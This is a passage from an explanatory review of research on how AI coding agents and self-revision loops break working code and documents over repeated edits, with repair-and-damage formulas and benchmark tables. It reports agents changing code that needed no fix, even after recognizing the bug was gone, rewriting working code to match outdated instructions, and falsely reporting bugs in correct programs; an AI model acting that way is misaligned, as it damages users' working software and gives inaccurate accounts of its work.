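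The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Starting from agent-written code lowered the success rate in 12 of 16 combinations of model and collection, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Across the models, the success rate fell by an average of about 4 percentage points on bug fixes and 8 on refactoring. The researchers ran each case only once, so some of the variation is chance. Where the two starting points gave different results, starting from the developers' code gave the better one 64.3% of the time.

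Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors were a better predictor. For example, an agent's version might return a default value where the original raised an error. When the agent's code contained such a change, the odds that only the developers' version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. A language model asked to trace the failures linked about a fifth of them directly to such a change.

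These hidden differences look like disruptions that the existing tests missed, but some may be harmless choices. The project's developers wrote the later issue and its tests around their own code, so an agent's version could fail because it was different, even if it was equally good. The models may also have seen the original code in training, which would make it easier for them to extend. Both problems favor the developers' code, so the real disadvantage of building on agents' work is probably somewhat smaller than measured.

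### Whether this covers current models

None of these comparisons of faults covers the frontier models of late 2026. Llama 3.3 is two years old. The OpenHands and AutoCodeRover patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the SWE-agent patches came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The four agents solved only 22% to 34% of the test issues. The AIDev studies describe the agents of 2025, and Patel and colleagues' models are well behind current ones.

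*TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on numerical computing software, gives more recent figures. In its tests, 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches broke at least one existing test, compared with 27.1% for Claude 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's Codex rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in 5.5, although each version solved more tasks than the last. These rates are higher than those for human fixes, but the two are not comparable. The human studies counted faults that had escaped the developers' checks, whereas *TensorBench* counted failing tests, which would normally stop a patch from being merged.

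The closest available comparison between current models and developers measures only the size of their edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026) includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the same issues, Opus 5.5 changed 0.82 times as many lines of code as the developers, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.85 times as many, and the median across all the models was 0.86. These models don't seem to rewrite half a project, as OpenHands used to, but small edits can still break things.

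## Does another round of fixing help or harm?

Most comparisons so far counted the faults in a single patch. A critique loop continues after the first patch, so the model can repair damage from earlier rounds, but it can also spoil work that is already correct. Whether another round helps depends on how often each happens and how likely the work is to be correct already.

### When one more round starts to hurt

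Suppose that a fraction q of some collection of programs is correct, and that each round of revision has a repair rate of α and a damage rate of β. The correct programs afterwards are the ones that survived the round plus the ones it repaired:

new q = q × (1 − β) + (1 − q) × α

Subtracting the old q gives the change:

change in q = (1 − q)α − qβ

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, use this formula to show when a loop should stop. Another round lowers q on average whenever

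q > α / (α + β)

For a single program, q is the probability that it is correct, given whatever checks it has passed.

For example, with a repair rate of 0.30 and a damage rate of 0.05, the threshold is about 86%. If 60 of 100 programs are correct, a round should repair 12 and break three. If 95 are correct, a round at the same rates should repair one or two and break about five, because only five programs need fixing and 95 can be broken.

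Reitich (2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio in *Correction and Corruption*. Revision breaks even when the repair rate is q/(1 − q) times the damage rate, where q is the share already correct. That is three times at 75% correct and 19 times at 95%, so revising nearly finished work is likely to do more harm than good unless the model almost never damages what is already correct.

This effect can make a model that spoils a smaller share of its correct answers look worse than one that spoils a larger share. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models answer questions and then reconsider without any new information. Llama 3.1 8B initially got 17.4% of a set of math problems right. When it reconsidered, it spoiled 19.1% of its correct answers and fixed 35.0% of its wrong ones, so its score rose by 25.5 points. The larger Llama 3.1 70B initially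 got 89.3% right on a reading test. It spoiled only 5.4% of its correct answers and also fixed 35.0% of its wrong ones, but its score fell by 1.1 points because it had few wrong answers to fix.

Reitich applies the same arithmetic to an older result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 math problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reconsidered its answers. GPT-4 must have changed at least eight correct answers to wrong ones. To make up for those eight, it would have had to correct eight of the nine it had first got wrong.

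The formula treats work as either right or wrong. If a program fails one test before a revision and ten tests after it, it counts as incorrect both times, so the new faults don't appear in β. Most large programs always have some known bug, so a count of broken behaviors would be more informative for them than q.

### Where repeated rounds lead

If α and β stay the same from round to round, q moves towards the threshold and settles there, because that is the level at which repairs and damage balance. Writing q* for α/(α + β), the level after n rounds is

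qₙ = q* + (1 − α − β)ⁿ × (q₀ − q*)

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. When it started from correct programs and made one edit per round, α was 0.062 and β was 0.293. This gives a long-run level of

0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293) ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. If every program were correct at the start, the formula predicts that 71% would be correct after one round, 52% after two, 27% after five and 18% after ten.

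These predictions are only approximate, partly because programs differ. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, a 2025 paper on repeated self-correction, derives the same kind of formula with a separate pair of rates for each question. Averaging over many programs hides these differences. Programs that break easily tend to do so in the early rounds, so those still correct later are less likely to break than average, and the overall damage rate falls.

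The starting point also matters, although under the formula it shouldn't in the long run. When Gemini started from incorrect programs, α was 0.023 and β was 0.261, which would give a long-run level of 8% instead of 17%. One possible reason is that in the runs that began with correct programs, the model was only repairing its own damage. Undoing a recent change may be easier than finding somebody else's bug.

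The formula also describes programs moving steadily between correct and incorrect, but real loops can get stuck. A model with its output randomness turned off always gives the same reply to the same program, so once a program reappears, the loop repeats everything that followed its first appearance. Some runs therefore end at a fixed point, where the program stops changing, and others end in a cycle, where the model makes and undoes the same changes forever.

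### Bugs that weren't there

Wang-Lin and colleagues took 20 problems from programming contests and 40 human submissions to each, some correct and some not. The median program was about 40 lines long. Problems had 23 hidden tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

In each round, the model received the current program and instructions to fix it. It saw no test results or earlier versions of the program, roughly as if a user had approved every change without looking. In one version of the loop, it could replace a single passage or answer that there were no bugs. In the other, it wrote out the whole program again.

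Both models in the study kept reporting bugs in correct programs and then "fixing" them. The table gives the rates per round with randomness turned off, along with the threshold above which another round would hurt. Qwen2.5-7B is a small open model from 2024.

| Model | Type of edit | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
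| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single | Incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | Incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single | Incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | Incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

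The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in seven of the eight rows. The exception was Gemini's rewrites of incorrect programs, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's damage rates for incorrect starting programs are rough estimates, because it repaired so few of them that it had few correct programs to damage.

In one of its cycles, Gemini replaced `l - k + 1`, an expression for the length of a piece of text, with `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. It gave a reason each time, but its explanation in the first round ended with the length as `l - k + 1`, the expression its edit removed.

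Some cycles alternated between correct and incorrect programs, so whether the user got a working one depended on when the loop stopped. Fixed points, where the code stopped changing, did not reliably indicate success either. Some occurred because the model replaced a passage with an identical one or tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the program. A loop that stops at any fixed point would count both cases as successes.

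Single edits led to more cycles than whole-file rewrites, and the loop took longer to settle. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent. After a single edit, another part of the program may need a matching change, and the model has to discover this in a later round without knowing what it did before. The single-edit instructions also asked the model to reason first, so the researchers tested whole-file rewrites with the same reasoning step and concluded that the single edits caused the extra cycles.

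A model can rewrite 40 lines without losing track of much, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that small edits are safer. In a large project, a rewrite can go as badly as the OpenHands patch that ran to more than 500,000 lines for one issue.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen for whatever controlled its tendency to edit. They asked it whether each program contained a bug and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for programs Qwen confidently labeled buggy and subtracted the average for those it confidently labeled correct. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and they could shift Qwen's activations either way along it.

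Pushing away from "buggy" stopped all edits, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect one was repaired. With a stronger push, Qwen judged a program that printed "Hello, Word!" to be correct. Pushing toward "buggy" made it invent problems, and it described one working program as "correct and contains a bug". The labels used to find this direction came from Qwen's own verdicts rather than from tests, so the direction probably tracks whether Qwen treats a program as buggy rather than whether the program has a bug. Moving along it raises or lowers α and β together but doesn't make Qwen better at telling good code from bad.

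### Finding a correct program and losing it

Gao and colleagues came closer to how coding agents work by giving the model test results. They took 30 short Python functions with bugs from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and had Qwen2.5-7B revise each one three times, even after it was correct. They did this five times with each of six kinds of feedback, for 900 runs in total. A function counted as correct only if it passed the tests that the model could see and two other sets that it couldn't see.

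The table shows the percentage of functions that were correct after each revision for four of the six kinds of feedback. A test report gave the number of tests passed and details of up to three failures. An outdated report described the version before the current one.

| Feedback | After one revision | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current test report | 82.0 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Current pass or fail only | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
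| Outdated test report | 68.7 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| None | 68.7 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

With current test reports, results were best after one revision, but much of the gain disappeared in the second round. By the end, 16% of the runs had produced a correct version and then lost it. Counting a run as a success if any of its versions passed would hide these losses, because the share of such runs rose from 82.0% to 84.7% and then to 85.3%.

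These totals imply the repair and damage rates for the second round. Each kind of feedback had 150 runs, and with current reports 123 functions were correct after the first revision and 101 after the second. Only four runs reached a correct version for the first time in the second round, so the model must have repaired four of the 27 incorrect functions (a repair rate of about 15%) and broken 26 of the 123 correct ones (a damage rate of about 21%). In the first round, when every function had a bug, it had repaired 82% of them. Most of the easy bugs were now gone, and the threshold above which another round breaks more functions than it repairs had fallen to about 41%, far below the 82% that were already correct.

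If the second-round rates had continued, about 58% of the functions would have been correct after the third revision. Instead, 69.3% were, slightly more than after the second. The most fragile functions had probably already broken, and a function that was correct one round ago may be easier to repair than one that has never worked. Predictions based on a single round's pair of rates can therefore be far off, even for the next round.

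The other kinds of feedback produced no such drop in the second round. Gao and colleagues conclude that more rounds neither consistently help nor consistently hurt. They also stress that they forced the model to keep revising, whereas a sensible loop would stop once a function passed its tests.

### Outdated failure reports

These runs don't give a fair comparison of how much damage each kind of feedback does, because the feedback also affected which functions became correct. If detailed reports helped the model fix harder functions, for example, those functions might also be easier to break again, which would make the reports look more harmful than they were.

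Gao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that tested every kind of feedback on the same starting code. They chose one incorrect and one correct version of each of 27 functions. For each kind of feedback, the model made five separate attempts at a single revision of each version, which gave 135 revisions of the incorrect code and 135 of the correct code. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and this time the model could return the code unchanged.

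| Feedback | 7B: incorrect functions repaired | 14B: incorrect functions repaired | 7B: correct functions broken | 14B: correct functions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail only | 105 | 115 | 0 | 4 |
| Current test report | 113 | 120 | 5 | 4 |
| None | 97 | 126 | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 105 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated test report | Not tested | Not tested | 12 | 34 |

The outdated report presented the incorrect version's failures as results for the correct one. It led the 14B model to break 34 of the 135 correct functions, compared with four when the report was current. Of the study's 12 planned comparisons, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

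One exercise involved a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. The incorrect version shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4. When the 7B model received the correct version with the old failure report, it changed 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, and its only false statement was that they described the current code. The 14B model did not make this mistake, but it broke correct versions of 12 of the 27 functions.

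False information may not explain all of this damage. The 14B model also broke 17 correct functions when it received neutral text of the same length as the report, and the difference from the 34 it broke with the report was not significant after statistical correction. Reitich found a similar effect with 357 programs that already passed their tests. Revision broke 28 of them, but 100 when the instructions also included material from another model. More context is useful when it supplies a missing fact, but it can also prompt unnecessary edits.

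Current reports did very little harm. The 7B model "broke" five functions when given a current report, all in one exercise where it replied that it was done without returning any code. It is fair to count this as damage because it would leave a loop without a working program, but the model hadn't added a new fault to the code.

With current reports, the threshold calculated from the 14B model's rates is about 97%, compared with 17% for Gemini's single edits to correct programs. Part of this difference arises because Gao and colleagues used only functions for which the 7B model had already produced a correct version. Up-to-date test results and permission to leave code alone probably also helped. The researchers also tested loops that reject harmful revisions, which prevented some damage but also led to fewer repairs.

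Old information can mislead newer agents too. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on 40 projects with instructions that no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the old instructions, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Anthropic's Claude Code never did this. When the researchers added one sentence to make the agents follow the existing code, Codex CLI stopped rewriting it. Codex CLI was following project instructions, not answering a bug report, but it damaged the code for much the same reason as Qwen.

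### Ten rounds of "improvement"

Security can get worse over repeated rounds even while the features that users see still work. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had no known vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, revise each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human review between rounds. They checked the resulting 400 versions with analysis tools and by hand.

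| What the instructions asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds and 6.2 in the last three. The study's best-known figure is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Since the original programs had no known critical vulnerabilities, this rise must be measured from a later version.

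In one case, GPT-4o was asked only for a general improvement to some database lookup code. The original code kept users' input separate from its database commands so that users couldn't insert commands of their own. By the second round, GPT-4o had removed this separation to simplify the code. By the fourth, it was building commands by joining pieces of text, and by the tenth, the program had several vulnerabilities of the kind the original had avoided. In another case, the model removed a check on the limits of a block of memory in the first round because it had been asked to make the code faster.

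The two-state model shows why this experiment was likely to find harm. If every program starts out secure, q is 1, so (1 − q)α is zero and the first round can only maintain or reduce security. But Shukla and colleagues found that 27% of the rounds with security instructions improved security on balance, mostly in the first three rounds. Given the starting point, the AI model must have been adding extra protections or repairing flaws from earlier rounds.

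Most of the instructions also had little to do with fixing flaws. New features add code and therefore more places for vulnerabilities, whoever writes them, and the study had no group of human programmers making the same changes. Vulnerabilities did tend to rise with the complexity of the code. The security instructions were the closest to a critique loop and led to the fewest vulnerabilities, but 100 rounds of trying to make secure programs more secure still introduced 38 new ones.

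A 2026 follow-up covering three models had more mixed results. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports that 43.7% of GPT-4o's runs had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. The rest had the same number or fewer. The review cautions that studies of this kind have used few models and few starting programs.

### Newer models

Most of the rates above come from small or old models, some of which had to keep revising even when they found nothing wrong. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 recent contest problems rated medium or hard. Then either the same model or the other one reviewed each program and returned a final version. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

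| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Incorrect programs repaired | Correct programs broken | Correct after review | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 | 90% |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 | 91% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 | 71% |

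These repair rates are far higher than those in Wang-Lin and colleagues' study, and the damage rates are mostly much lower. Review clearly improved GPT-5.5's programs, only 72% of which were correct beforehand. But 91% of Claude's programs were already correct. That figure didn't change when Claude reviewed them, and it fell to 83% when GPT-5.5 did.

The high starting point explains only part of that loss. If GPT-5.5 had repaired and broken Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, the share of correct programs would have fallen by about one percentage point, but it fell by almost nine. Claude's ten failures were probably on the hardest problems, which would explain why GPT-5.5 repaired few of them, but not why it broke more of the correct ones. In one case, it replaced a working method of finding medians with one that failed the hidden tests. Xiang and colleagues had the impression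 that GPT-5.5 tended to start over when it was unsure, while Claude tended to repair one part and keep the rest, but they didn't measure this.

The experiment covered one round of review, and ten failures are too few to give a reliable repair rate for Claude's programs. Some repairs were trivial. For one problem, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring software from reading GPT-5.5's program. The instructions always asked for a complete final program, which may have encouraged rewriting.

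Strong models have had mixed results outside programming too. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, had models repeatedly correct their own answers to math and reasoning questions. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4, but GPT-5 and several others got worse. Self-correction helped or did no harm only when the rate at which models turned correct answers into wrong ones was below about 0.5%. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found gains for most models and tasks. The share of all answers that changed from correct to wrong was at most 2.1% on SAT questions but reached 13.25% on harder tests.

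Telling a model that its answer is right prevents most of this damage. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models told this kept 97% to 99.9% of their correct answers. The same study found that almost all the benefit of revising came in the first round. A reliable test can provide similar information about a program, which may be why loops with outside feedback have done better. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving from round to round, while other models soon stopped improving. In *A-ProS* (2026), GPT-5 revised its programs using comments from a second model, and most of the problems it solved took three rounds or fewer. But if a loop like this stops at the first program that passes, its success rate cannot fall, because no later round can break that program.

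None of these studies reports both rates for the leading models of late 2026. There is better evidence that fairly recent coding agents often edit programs that need no repair. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 real bug reports, each paired with code in which developers had already fixed the bug. The agents should have changed, at most, tests and documentation. The agents, which ran on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, changed the code itself in 35% to 65% of cases.

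Many of the unnecessary edits the study counted may have been harmless, but each one risked breaking something. More thinking time made no significant difference to how often models made them. In about a quarter of the runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an unnecessary edit, it had already recognized that the bug was gone.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more. When Gloaguen and colleagues told the agents to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if it was gone, Sonnet left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. Telling them to reproduce the bug and then fix it, without saying they could leave the code alone, did not help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini edit more often.

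The researchers then tried 150 cases in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly, so the code still needed an edit. Given only the bug report, Sonnet edited the code in 29% of these cases, compared with 35% of the cases in which the bug was already fixed. The two sets of cases were not identical, but Sonnet was evidently poor at judging when code needed more work. The instructions that had prevented many unnecessary edits also prevented necessary ones. With them, Sonnet edited the badly patched code in only 18.7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 6.4%.

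## What happens over long runs of edits to codebases and documents?

The loops described so far mostly worked on one small program with a fixed goal. Software that people rely on keeps changing for years, and each edit has to fit with the earlier ones. A mistake can stay in the code for months while other work comes to depend on it. A few rounds of revision can't show whether such mistakes accumulate, level off or get repaired.

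### Months of maintenance in 20 rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests long-term maintenance using the histories of real Python projects. It pairs earlier versions of the projects with later ones and keeps the 100 pairs with the longest histories. These pairs come from 68 projects, and the two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) apart. The task is to develop the earlier version until it passes the later version's tests.

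Two AI agents, normally running on the same model, do this in rounds:

1. A program runs the later version's tests on the current code and lists those that fail.
2. An "architect" agent studies the failures and writes up to five requirements, which describe what the code should do but not how.
3. A "programmer" agent edits the code to meet the requirements. It may read the tests but not run them.
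4. The program runs the tests again, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

If an edit breaks a test, that test appears on the next list of failures, so the architect can ask for a repair. But the loop keeps every edit, including harmful ones. All the tests are also visible checks, so *SWE-CI* can't show whether the code would pass tests the agents had never seen.

### Normalized change and EvoScore

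Let n be the number of tests that the current version passes, s the number that the starting version passed, and t the number that the developers' later version passes. The normalized change, a, is

a = (n − s) / (t − s) if n is at least s

a = (n − s) / s if n is less than s

Suppose the starting version passes 80 tests and the developers' later version passes 100. A version that passes 90 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. A version that passes 60 is 20 below the starting 80, so it scores −20/80, or −0.25. The score is 1 when the gap is closed and −1 when every test that originally passed now fails.

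EvoScore averages the normalized change over all N rounds, with more weight on later ones:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ, summing over rounds i = 1 to N

The weight γ is at least 1, and when it equals 1, every round counts equally. The invented example below compares an agent that starts well and then breaks things with one that improves steadily.

| Agent | Tests passed in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Normalized change | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
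|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts well | 96, 90, 84 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Improves steadily | 84, 90, 96 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Both measures use net counts, so an edit that fixes ten tests and breaks four scores the same as one that fixes six and breaks none. Because EvoScore can rise even when edits break many tests, Chen, Xu and colleagues counted regressions separately.

### Regressions in SWE-CI

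In a test of 20 models from eight companies, most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, avoided regressions in more than half.

Even a fairly low risk in each round can produce such results. If all 20 rounds carried the same independent risk, 6.7% per round would leave a quarter of tasks free of regressions, and 3.4% would leave half. The stronger models also finished many tasks early, which gave them fewer chances to break something. Chen, Xu and colleagues did not measure how often the original developers broke tests over the same period, so it is unclear whether the agents were worse than people.

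Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, while the share of tests that each regression broke shrank for 11. These majorities are small. If each model were equally likely to go either way, at least 12 of 20 would show a rise about a quarter of the time. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that models solve the easy requirements first and then use trial and error on the hard ones, making frequent small edits. Later versions also usually pass more tests, so an edit can break more of them.

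Most of the progress came in the first four rounds. Weaker models often used all 20 rounds without finishing, and most models fully solved fewer than half of the tasks. But newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were especially large for models released in 2026. The long-run damage therefore varied between models, even within this one benchmark.

Code quality is harder to judge. On the tasks they solved, all 20 models changed fewer lines than the developers had, and 15 scored better on a measure of coding style. Yet all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, a formula that penalizes complicated code. Chen, Xu and colleagues think the developers' extra lines improved the code's structure, though they did not test whether that structure made later changes easier.

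### Building on their own code

*SWE-CI* starts from code that people wrote. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that such tests overstate how well agents continue working on their own code. In *SlopCodeBench*, by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), agents start with an empty folder, write a program to a specification, and extend it several times as the specification grows.

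One of the 36 problems is to build a tool for searching source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the first version would have to rewrite much of it later. Unlike the agents in *SWE-CI*, agents working on these problems never see the tests or learn which ones they failed.

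None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and passed all the new tests at 28.1%. So at about 26 stages, it passed the new tests but failed at least one carried over from an earlier stage. Some of these failures are probably not regressions, because the older features had never worked, but they do show that errors stayed in the code while the agent built on top of them.

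Across the models, success on tests of the core features fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Part of this drop may reflect harder requests, since Orlanski and colleagues did not give agents the same late requests with sound code to start from. Runs that crashed also scored zero at every remaining stage.

The study also measured "structural erosion", the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions. Each function's mass is its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly identical code for each of seven options.

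Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects whose trend the researchers measured. It averaged 0.68 in agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human projects. But most of the human projects were established, and a new program that gains a major feature at every stage might become tangled faster no matter who writes it.

Erosion also did not predict failure. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next stage was practically zero (−0.018). Its correlation with the next stage's cost was 0.167, so tangled code may have been slightly more expensive to extend. Agents told to avoid clutter started with cleaner code, but the code generally declined at about the same rate afterwards, and the share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Erosion might matter more over longer runs, but these problems had at most eight stages.

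### Current models

By November 2026, researchers had results for models close to the frontier. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. The model could run the code and write its own tests. Hidden tests then checked the new feature and all the earlier ones, but the model never saw the results.

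The table shows five of the ten models. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test, even if something broke and the agent repaired it along the way.

| Model | Requests completed (%) | Chains completed (%) | Chains with a regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 53.2 | 35.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9 | 51.1 | 30.1 |
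| Kimi K3 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

Between 57% and 77% of chains had no regression, a much higher share than most models achieved in *SWE-CI*. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but these agents could also run tests while they worked and had different tasks.

The agents completed 95% of individual requests on average. If each of 20 requests carried an independent 5% risk of failure, about 36% of chains would finish without a mistake. The actual share was 39%. The risk of a new failure also did not fall as the chains went on, so the agents seem to have faced a fairly steady risk at each request, much as in the toy calculation for ordinary maintenance errors.

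Repairs raised the share of chains that ended in working order from 39% to 51%, but most errors remained. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again. Requests also failed about twice as often when the code they built on was already broken. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of requests that built on sound code and 78.1% of those that built on at least three failed requests.

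The harm came mainly from undetected mistakes, not from AI authorship itself. When Cuadron and Gupta used only code that had passed the hidden tests, agents did nearly as well starting from their own code as from the developers', with a difference of at most four percentage points for any model. This is compatible with the finding that agents look better when they start from human code, if most of the trouble in agents' code comes from errors that nobody caught. The agents were poor at catching errors, and when asked whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

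After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. But the share with a broken test also rose by three to nine points, so some of the repairs caused new damage.

Other recent benchmarks found that agents had similar trouble recovering from errors or handling long chains of changes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which had ten agents extend software features in two to ten stages, agents failed to notice an earlier error about 95% of the time. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did tell the agents what had failed. Across all 12 models, only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two corrective revisions, though the strongest model completed 72.1% of the tasks.

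Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, used much larger steps, each with a budget of two to four hours. Claude Opus 5.5 did best but completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. The tasks averaged about eight steps, so a success rate of 82% per step would produce that result. A step can fail because of new or old features, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents broke working code.

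### Documents that slowly change

Most documents have no tests to rerun, so researchers need another way to check whether edits have preserved the content. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used edits that can be undone. In one, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original.

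The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, for documents in 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, music notation and program code. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The one for recipes, for example, gives 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not. If s is the original document, the score after k edits is

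RS@k = similarity(s, document after k/2 round trips)

The table gives this score as a percentage for six of the 19 models. None is among the leading models of late 2026.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
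| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so short tests would have missed some of the differences between models.

The losses slowed but did not stop. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing the same proportion as in its first round trip, it would have scored about 56% after 20 edits, not 71.5%. In a longer experiment, it scored 72.9% after 20 edits, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100. Documents that are easy to damage are probably damaged early, as fragile programs are in the repair and damage model. The longer runs also repeated the same few tasks, although the models still made new mistakes on them.

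These averages obscure how suddenly individual documents lost content. A typical document came through most round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. For every model, drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had included at least one such drop, compared with 55% of GPT-5.4's. Someone who found the first few edits sound could easily stop checking too soon.

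Later sessions were also unlikely to repair the errors. Once a model has changed a figure in a ledger, the next session receives only the new figure, with no sign that it is wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly introduced errors into it, which readers may find harder to notice.

Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly without running any tests. Laban and colleagues connect this to training, since models do best in fields where a program can check their answers. Giving models tools for running code and editing files did not help in the other fields. GPT-5.4's final score was 71.5% without tools and 68.3% with them, although the researchers used only a basic setup. Scores were also lower on longer documents, with GPT-5.4 ending at 91.4% on the shortest ones and 59.9% on those ten times as long.

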